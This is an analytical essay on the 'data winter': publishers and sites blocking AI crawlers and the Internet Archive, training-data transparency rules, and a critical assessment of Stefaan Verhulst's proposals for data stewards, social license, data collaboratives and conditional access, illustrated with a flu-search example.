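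The sharp fall in the Wayback Machine's copies of news homepages in 2025, which people sometimes cite, is poor evidence that publishers are closing their sites. Nieman Lab found that the Wayback Machine saved 1.2 million copies of 100 major news homepages between January and mid-May 2025, but only 148,628 over the next four and a half months, a fall of 87%. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Nieman Lab that some of its own archiving projects had broken down in May, as Gizmodo reported. The fall still left a gap in the record.

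The publishers' blocks still matter most where a local paper has no other archive. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with few newspapers left, says he relies heavily on the Archive for articles from outlets that have closed.

### Are publishers right to close?

Publishers have good reason to complain that AI crawlers send them little traffic. A search engine copies a page but sends back readers, who see adverts or subscribe. *Towards an Agent-First Web* cites Cloudflare figures from mid-2025 showing that Google's search crawler took about 14 pages for each visitor it sent, while OpenAI's took 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Cloudflare sells protection from crawlers, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but the differences are so large that some exaggeration would hardly affect the comparison.

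Few publishers are paid for any of this, and the deals that exist are mostly secret. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly known data deals and found the value of only 16, which total $677 million. Only six mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material. Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Payment may well persuade a large publisher to reopen its archive to an AI company, but it doesn't help a researcher with no budget.

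The case for blocking the Internet Archive is weaker. Publishers that have blocked AI companies' crawlers fear the companies will copy their articles from the Wayback Machine instead. The Next Web calls this argument coherent, and notes that a 2023 Washington Post analysis found data from the Archive in major training sets. Yet no publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles that way, and the Archive says it limits and monitors bulk access. News publishers that blocked AI crawlers also lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton reported by PPC Land.

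In *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone*, Shayne Longpre sympathizes with websites that fight back, but he worries about the security monitors, accessibility tools, archives, journalists and academics that also depend on crawlers. If sites respond to AI companies with logins, paywalls and tolls, these groups will face the same barriers with far less money to get past them. The evidence from repositories and Common Crawl supports him. The national counts suggest that most of the web is still open to polite crawlers, but they can't detect network blocking, which leaves no trace in the files Lawenda collected.

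The technology writer Molly White, in *Wait, not like that*, goes further and argues that people who share their work freely should stop building walls. Stricter licences won't help, she says, because AI companies already train on work whose owners reserve all rights. Walls mostly hurt the intended readers. Paywalls exclude the poor, and puzzles that check whether a visitor is human exclude some disabled people. White sees no harm in a child learning about compound interest from a chatbot trained on Wikipedia. She objects when AI companies strain Wikipedia's servers and, by giving it no credit, cut off its supply of donors and editors. She would rather make them pay for a separate high-volume channel, as Wikimedia already does.

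White is persuasive about Wikipedia, whose contributors wanted anyone to reuse their work. Her argument is weaker for a newspaper that needs subscription revenue to pay its reporters. She expects contracts and collective bargaining to succeed where copyright has failed, but both depend on AI companies agreeing to terms, and a repository can't bargain with the unknown operator of a bot. When its server is about to crash, blocking is the only immediate option its staff have.

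### Can outsiders check what AI models learned from?

AI companies have closed their own data too. Outside researchers need to know what a model trained on because, if the training data included a test's questions, a high score may only show that the model memorised the answers. An auditor who can see that the data contains little Swahili, or few medical records from women, also knows where to look for failures. People want to know whether a company used their work. Outsiders need access to evaluation data as well, since a claim that a model passed a safety test means little if they can't see the questions. Longpre and colleagues could do their audit only because the three collections they studied are public.

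EU law now requires developers that have released general-purpose AI models since August 2025 to publish a summary of the training content. Those with older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template asks developers to name the large public datasets and the crawlers they used, and to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by volume of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. The template doesn't require the data itself, so a newspaper can learn that it was a major source but not which of its articles were scraped, and an evaluator can't check whether a particular test question was in the data.

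Verhulst wants someone to track such access over time. In his 2026 essay on the AI Index, Stanford's yearly statistical report on AI, he complains that it measures investment and capability in detail and has only three pages on data bottlenecks. He suggests five indicators:

- how far independent researchers can get at training and evaluation data
- how many good real-world datasets are available for public-interest uses
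- how open or enclosed data ecosystems are
- what legal and governance barriers stop data sharing between sectors
- whether intermediaries exist to help with reuse

This is a sensible response to the lack of a threshold for his "winter", but he doesn't say how to measure any of them. The third nearly restates the question. The first would be the easiest to start with, since someone could read the EU summaries and score what each company reveals.

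### Has scarce data slowed AI down?

In the same essay, Verhulst suggests that the data winter may also hurt AI companies. He cites projections that developers could run out of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032, and says that the seemingly exponential growth in AI capability may be approaching a structural limit.

There is no sign of that ceiling yet, even if the supply of fresh web text is tightening. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On 20 November 2026, METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

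METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a program can check whether an answer works and developers can train a model on its own successful attempts. Progress in software therefore needs less new human writing than improving answers in a language with few books online. METR's result is evidence against a general ceiling on progress, but particular subjects could still face shortages. Text could also still run out, since the projections extend to 2032.

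Rapid progress at the leading companies is very weak evidence about anyone else's access, because those companies keep what they scraped before the blocks went up, and they can buy licences and learn from their own users. A university can still download Common Crawl's old pages for free, so it has lost less of the past than the word "winter" suggests. But it increasingly lacks recent material from the sites that block Common Crawl, many of them the news sites it would most want to study.

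## What does Verhulst propose, and would it work?

In the November 2025 paper that lists eight forces behind the data winter, Verhulst also proposes five interventions:

- change norms and incentives so that people treat data as essential infrastructure
- turn promises of openness into action that someone can enforce
- pay for professional data stewards in every sector
- rebuild trust with new forms of governance, such as social license and "digital self-determination", the principle that people and communities keep a say over data about them
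- create lasting data commons for fairer reuse

Many of these proposals predate Verhulst's warnings of a data winter. He helped define the data collaborative in 2015 and co-wrote a position paper on data stewards in 2020, so some of his remedies have a track record to check.

The example of flu searches, which Verhulst used in his interview with Kapur, shows how these remedies fit together.

### Starting with a question

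Verhulst argues in his CEPS commentary that data policy has concentrated on releasing datasets without saying what they are for. He wants governments and funders to invest in "question science". That means finding the questions that matter most to society, phrasing them so researchers can answer them, matching them to data sources, and writing them into funding rules. The 100 Questions, a GovLab project, applies this approach to one field at a time. Verhulst (2024) advised charities to run a similar project for their own sector to learn which data they need and which is missing.

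In the flu example, a health agency would ask the search company which districts will see more flu in the next two weeks. From that question, the company could tell that the agency needs weekly counts by district and no names. If the agency requested "health searches" instead, the company couldn't judge how much data to hand over.

There is some evidence that this helps. Bartolomucci and Bartalucci studied 16 collaboratives in *Designing data collaboratives' governance dimensions for long-term stability* and found that a clear need made a partnership easier to start and sustain. The Bendigo Data Co-op in Australia, which has suspended its work, struggled to find questions that all its partners thought worth answering. But when Bartolomucci and Bresolin (2025) reviewed 171 collaboratives in *Understanding data collaboratives ten years after their definition*, only 85 had a clear objective,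 so Verhulst's complaint about data without questions also applies to about half of the reviewed partnerships, which are of the kind he promotes.

The approach suits a health agency better than it suits exploratory researchers or election fact-checkers, who can't name their question in advance.

### The data steward

Someone at the search company then has to deal with the request, which Verhulst thinks is too often nobody's job.

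Verhulst's data steward looks for outsiders who could use an organisation's data well and arranges for them to do so safely, whereas a chief data officer usually manages data for the organisation's own benefit. The name is confusing because many companies already have "data stewards" who tidy definitions and check quality. In *Data Stewardship Decoded*, Verhulst (2025) concedes that the concept is ambiguous. He uses the term for a set of skills, a job, a kind of intermediary and a set of principles.

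In January 2026 he added the word "strategic" to mark out the outward-looking job. A strategic steward should work systematically (through a repeatable process rather than one-off favours), sustainably (with money and incentives behind the work) and responsibly. His Data Stewardship Canvas, a planning sheet, divides the work into seven functions. For the flu searches, they might look like this:

| Function | What the steward would do |
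|---|---|
| Purpose and problem definition | Agree with the health agency on the question |
| Data assessment and readiness | Check whether searches follow real illness or only news about flu |
| Stakeholder and partner engagement | Bring together the company, the agency and people who use the search engine |
| Risk, ethics and protection | Work out whether a small count could identify someone |
| Access design and governance | Choose between sending out totals and letting the agency run its analysis on the company's servers |
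| Value realisation and action | Make sure hospitals receive the warning and can act on it |
| Learning and adaptation | Compare the forecasts with actual cases and correct them |

Checking and correcting the forecasts is important because access to data doesn't guarantee accuracy. Google ran a service of this kind, Google Flu Trends, from 2008 to 2015. In the 2012–13 season it predicted about twice as many flu-related visits to doctors as the US health authorities recorded.

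The canvas is a sensible checklist, but it gives one office a lot to do. Verhulst says the functions matter more than the job title, so a company could divide them among several people. He told Kapur that several organisations already have equivalent roles. The GovLab's *Introducing DataStewards.net* (2026), which announced a website for the profession, still describes such roles as "emerging". Verhulst's January paper doesn't compare organisations that have a steward with similar ones that don't, so the claim that stewards increase access rests mostly on the reasoning that it helps to have someone in charge.

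### What the public agrees to

People who search for "fever and aching legs" haven't agreed to help forecast flu, and asking each of them before every new use would be impractical. Verhulst proposes a social license, meaning a community's continuing acceptance of a kind of reuse. IDSD Network's *A Facilitator's Guide to Establishing a Social License for Data Reuse* contrasts this with individual consent, which it calls "transactional and static". A person clicks once and then has little say when new partners, risks or uses appear.

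The fullest account is Verhulst, Zable and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining Data Governance for AI*, written with France's development agency. They describe three stages:

1. Establish what the community will accept, through meetings and a questionnaire.
2. Document it, by turning those preferences into clauses in a data-sharing agreement.
3. Enforce it, perhaps through the courts, community oversight, certification or software that checks compliance.

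Their toolkit covers only the first two stages. They leave enforcement to future research, which is a serious gap. If the health agency passed the flu data to an insurer, the search company might be able to sue under the agreement, but it isn't clear what the people who typed the searches could do.

The early stages are easier to try. In *Participatory Approaches to Responsible Data Reuse and Establishing a Social License*, Verhulst, Zahuranec and Zable cite The GovLab's "Data Assembly" in New York City, which asked residents to set conditions for reusing mobile phone data.

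For flu, Verhulst suggests two rules the public could agree to. One would allow data sharing whenever the data is anonymous, aggregated and useful to public health. The other would allow it only during a pandemic or medical emergency. The second rule would defeat much of the purpose, since an early warning is most useful before anyone has declared an emergency.

One privacy worry is that a community would be giving permission on behalf of members who might refuse. Verhulst replies that social license complements consent rather than replaces it. He also points to the harm from "missed use", such as an outbreak that nobody spots. But in the interview, which came out in the same month as the report, he speaks of moving "beyond the need to seek individual consent for each instance". Both statements can hold if individuals consent to the collection and the community decides about reuse. The community's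 decision would still override a member's objection to a particular reuse, and in the interview Verhulst doesn't offer that person an opt-out.

How much this matters depends on what the company releases. A weekly count for a district of 200,000 people reveals almost nothing about any of them. Individual search histories could reveal a pregnancy or an HIV test, and a vote at a citizens' assembly seems a weak justification for releasing them. The "community" is also hard to define when a search engine has users in nearly every country.

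### What the company releases, and whether anyone uses it

If the company, the health agency and perhaps a university reach an agreement, they have formed a data collaborative. Unlike open data, its data goes only to approved partners. The company might release weekly totals or a map. Facebook has published such maps, based on its users' locations. According to its *Privacy Matters* (2020), Facebook averaged figures across neighbouring areas and avoided map squares where very few people live. For some public datasets it also used differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data.

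Companies share most readily in emergencies. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the phone company Digicel worked with researchers from the Karolinska Institute and Columbia University, who used anonymised data from two million phones to track where people had gone. The results helped aid agencies decide where to send supplies during the cholera outbreak that followed. Every emergency collaborative in Bartolomucci and Bresolin's review included a business.

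The pandemic produced more examples. CrisisReady's *COVID-19 Mobility Data Network* evaluation drew on more than 70 people from teams around the world. Case studies from Chile, Thailand and the United States describe teams that built dashboards for policymakers and worked directly with ministers. These are mostly the data teams' own accounts, and policymakers may have used the dashboards without making better decisions.

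The sharing often stops when the emergency ends. Cuebiq, a location data supplier, says programmes launched during the pandemic stopped offering mobility data for research and public policy. Cuebiq was promoting its own programme at the time, so it had a reason to stress that others had left. Google also stopped publishing its flu estimates, though by then they had a poor reputation.

Collaboratives outside emergencies often fail to get past the pilot stage. Bartolomucci and Bresolin's review can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because it relied on public documents and left out projects with too little information online. Projects that ended without publicity are the most likely to be missing. The review sorts collaboratives by purpose and structure but doesn't measure whether they did any good.

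*Gender data for good* (Cookson and Carlitz, 2025) examines what happened after one partnership released its data. Meta had worked with the World Bank, UNICEF, CARE and others on a survey about gender equality at home. The survey reached 461,748 Facebook users in 208 countries and territories in July 2020, when lockdowns had made face-to-face surveys almost impossible. Cookson and Carlitz helped design and analyse it, so they had little reason to play down its success.

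They found 14 research articles that used or cited the survey. Only three used the individual responses, and members of the partnership had written two of those. Charities and UN bodies used the results to draw attention to women's lives in the pandemic, but Cookson and Carlitz found no specific policy or programme decision that relied on them. There were two main problems:

- Each partner wanted its own topics, so the survey asked a little about everything and researchers couldn't study any one subject closely.
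- Anyone who wanted the detailed data had to sign legal agreements and install special software, which came with a 42-page "quick start guide".

The survey collected new data, so it is only a partial test of reuse. But the partners had money, publicity and a company willing to share, which is more than most collaboratives have, and the data still had little traceable effect on policy.

Some collaboratives ended because the public didn't trust them. InBloom, which pooled American school records, and Sidewalk Toronto, a plan for a neighbourhood full of sensors, both collapsed amid disputes about privacy and who would control the data. Bartolomucci and Bartalucci also list partners' fading interest and lack of money among the usual reasons collaboratives fail after a pilot.

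The partnerships that lasted tended to start small, have a neutral intermediary (ideally a non-profit) and find income beyond their first grant. This fits Verhulst's advice well, but Bartolomucci and Bartalucci interviewed mostly people who worked for intermediaries, and they admit that this may exaggerate how much intermediaries matter. The study also appeared in *Data & Policy*, a journal that Verhulst edits.

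### Carnegie libraries for data

A data commons could outlast a single partnership. In his essay for CEPA, Verhulst proposes a network of public-interest data libraries, modelled on the 2,509 public libraries on which the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie spent almost $60 million. Each would collect, maintain and share good datasets. Groups from different sectors would run the libraries, and researchers and public-interest organisations would get priority. A flu library might keep years of weekly search counts, so a university could test a new forecasting method without negotiating with the search company again.

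Verhulst takes Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative, which has released a large collection of out-of-copyright books, as his model. Nobody can withhold permission to use those books, but a company can refuse to share its search records, and a library could not then lend them.

Money is the other difficulty. Carnegie generally paid for the building, while the town had to provide the land and pay the running costs. A data library would also need staff, security and computing power every year, and the essay doesn't say who would pay for them.

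### From open data to access with conditions

The latest version of Verhulst's thinking is a study from June 2026. Zable and Verhulst (2026), in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, report on two "forecasting studios", or structured discussions, with nineteen experts in all. They included Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, the chief statisticians of the World Bank and the OECD, and staff from Microsoft and the AI company Hugging Face. The experts named changes they had noticed, discussed the causes and tested each claim against their own experience. Zable and Verhulst kept the themes that came up in both studios and grouped them into seven "signals":

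1. The open-data model is under strain.
2. Machines increasingly produce and consume data, and AI stands between people and public information.
3. AI can infer sensitive facts without access to the original data.
4. Data infrastructure is becoming harder to pay for and maintain.
5. Rules are fragmenting across institutions and countries.
6. Governments want more control over data for reasons of sovereignty and security.
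7. Data sharing needs stronger incentives and a fairer division of the benefits.

A navigation app in Taiwan is an example of the third signal. It showed drivers accurate countdowns for red lights, although the government had never released the timings. The company had worked them out from the movements of its users' vehicles. A search company could likewise notice a flu outbreak whether or not it told the health agency.

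Zable and Verhulst acknowledge that the study's nineteen participants aren't a representative sample, that experts may defer to the most senior person in the room, and that the signals have no probabilities attached. The study shows what a well-connected group was worried about in 2025 and 2026, but it can't show how common any of these changes are.

Verhulst has moved far from the old ideal of open data. Zable and Verhulst report growing interest in access that depends on who is asking, what they want the data for, whether the holder trusts them and what the contributors get back. For example, a health agency might get detailed flu counts for free, while a drug company might have to pay for them or agree to fund local clinics. *Reimagining Data Governance in the Age of AI*, a review by Zahuranec, Singh and colleagues of The GovLab's work in 2025, also describes moving beyond "narrow notions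 of openness".

Supporters of open data could fairly object that this gives up what they won. Once access has conditions, someone has to judge each request and can turn down a critic. Verhulst answers that contributors who resent AI scraping may close their data altogether unless they can set terms. He and Zable still call openness "a foundational principle", and they warn that tighter control can build trust but can also fragment data further.

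His answer works for data that is already private. Nobody outside the search company can see its flu searches now, so even access under strict conditions would be an improvement. His answer works badly for budgets, weather records and laws, which governments should publish for everyone, including people they dislike. Zable and Verhulst complain that "open data" has become too broad a category, but they don't say which kinds should stay unconditionally open. Unless that is specified, an official who wants to hide something could call a refusal "differentiated access".

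### Goodwill or legal duty?

Stewards and collaboratives depend on data holders being willing to share, but many holders gain from keeping data closed. Facebook once agreed to give a group of researchers links that its users had shared, and charitable donors paid for the work. The researchers expected 2 million different links. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says* reports that one donor wasn't convinced Facebook had acted in bad faith, but found it hard to look back without "some degree of cynicism". Data holders' priorities can also change. Axios' *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (2024) linked the closure of CrowdTangle to Meta's broader retreat from news and politics.

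Verhulst first replies that companies often don't know how their data could help, so clearer requests and published success stories would persuade more of them to share it. That is probably true of a phone company or a water supplier, but it is less convincing for a social network when people want its data in order to criticise it.

By June 2026 he had conceded much of the objection. Zable and Verhulst write that data holders have little reason to share when the risks are immediate and the benefits go to someone else. They expect stewards and other brokers to face the same obstacles as before unless they have clear mandates, steady funding and enforceable rules.

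European law already supplies some of those rules. In addition to Article 40, the EU's Data Act lets public bodies require data from companies in a public emergency. That power wouldn't help an agency that wants to spot flu before it becomes an emergency.

In the CEPS commentary, Verhulst writes, "Legal frameworks alone don't unlock data." He argues that a law can create a right but can't build trust, negotiate an agreement or run a complicated sharing arrangement. The slow start of Article 40 supports his argument. X had so few people handling researchers' requests that it could have used a data steward.

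But X promised free access only after the European Commission had fined it, and it is hard to imagine a steward persuading it to do so. Brokers seem to do best when a public authority is already pressing the holder. The California Data Collaborative, which pools data on water use, told Bartolomucci and Bartalucci that the state had pressed water suppliers hard to save water and report how much they used. The suppliers had to produce the data anyway, and the collaborative gave them a way to use it.

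Verhulst's five interventions include enforceable action on openness. But the three priorities he set for Europe in March 2026 were better questions, social license and investment in data stewards, none of which would oblige a company to share data.
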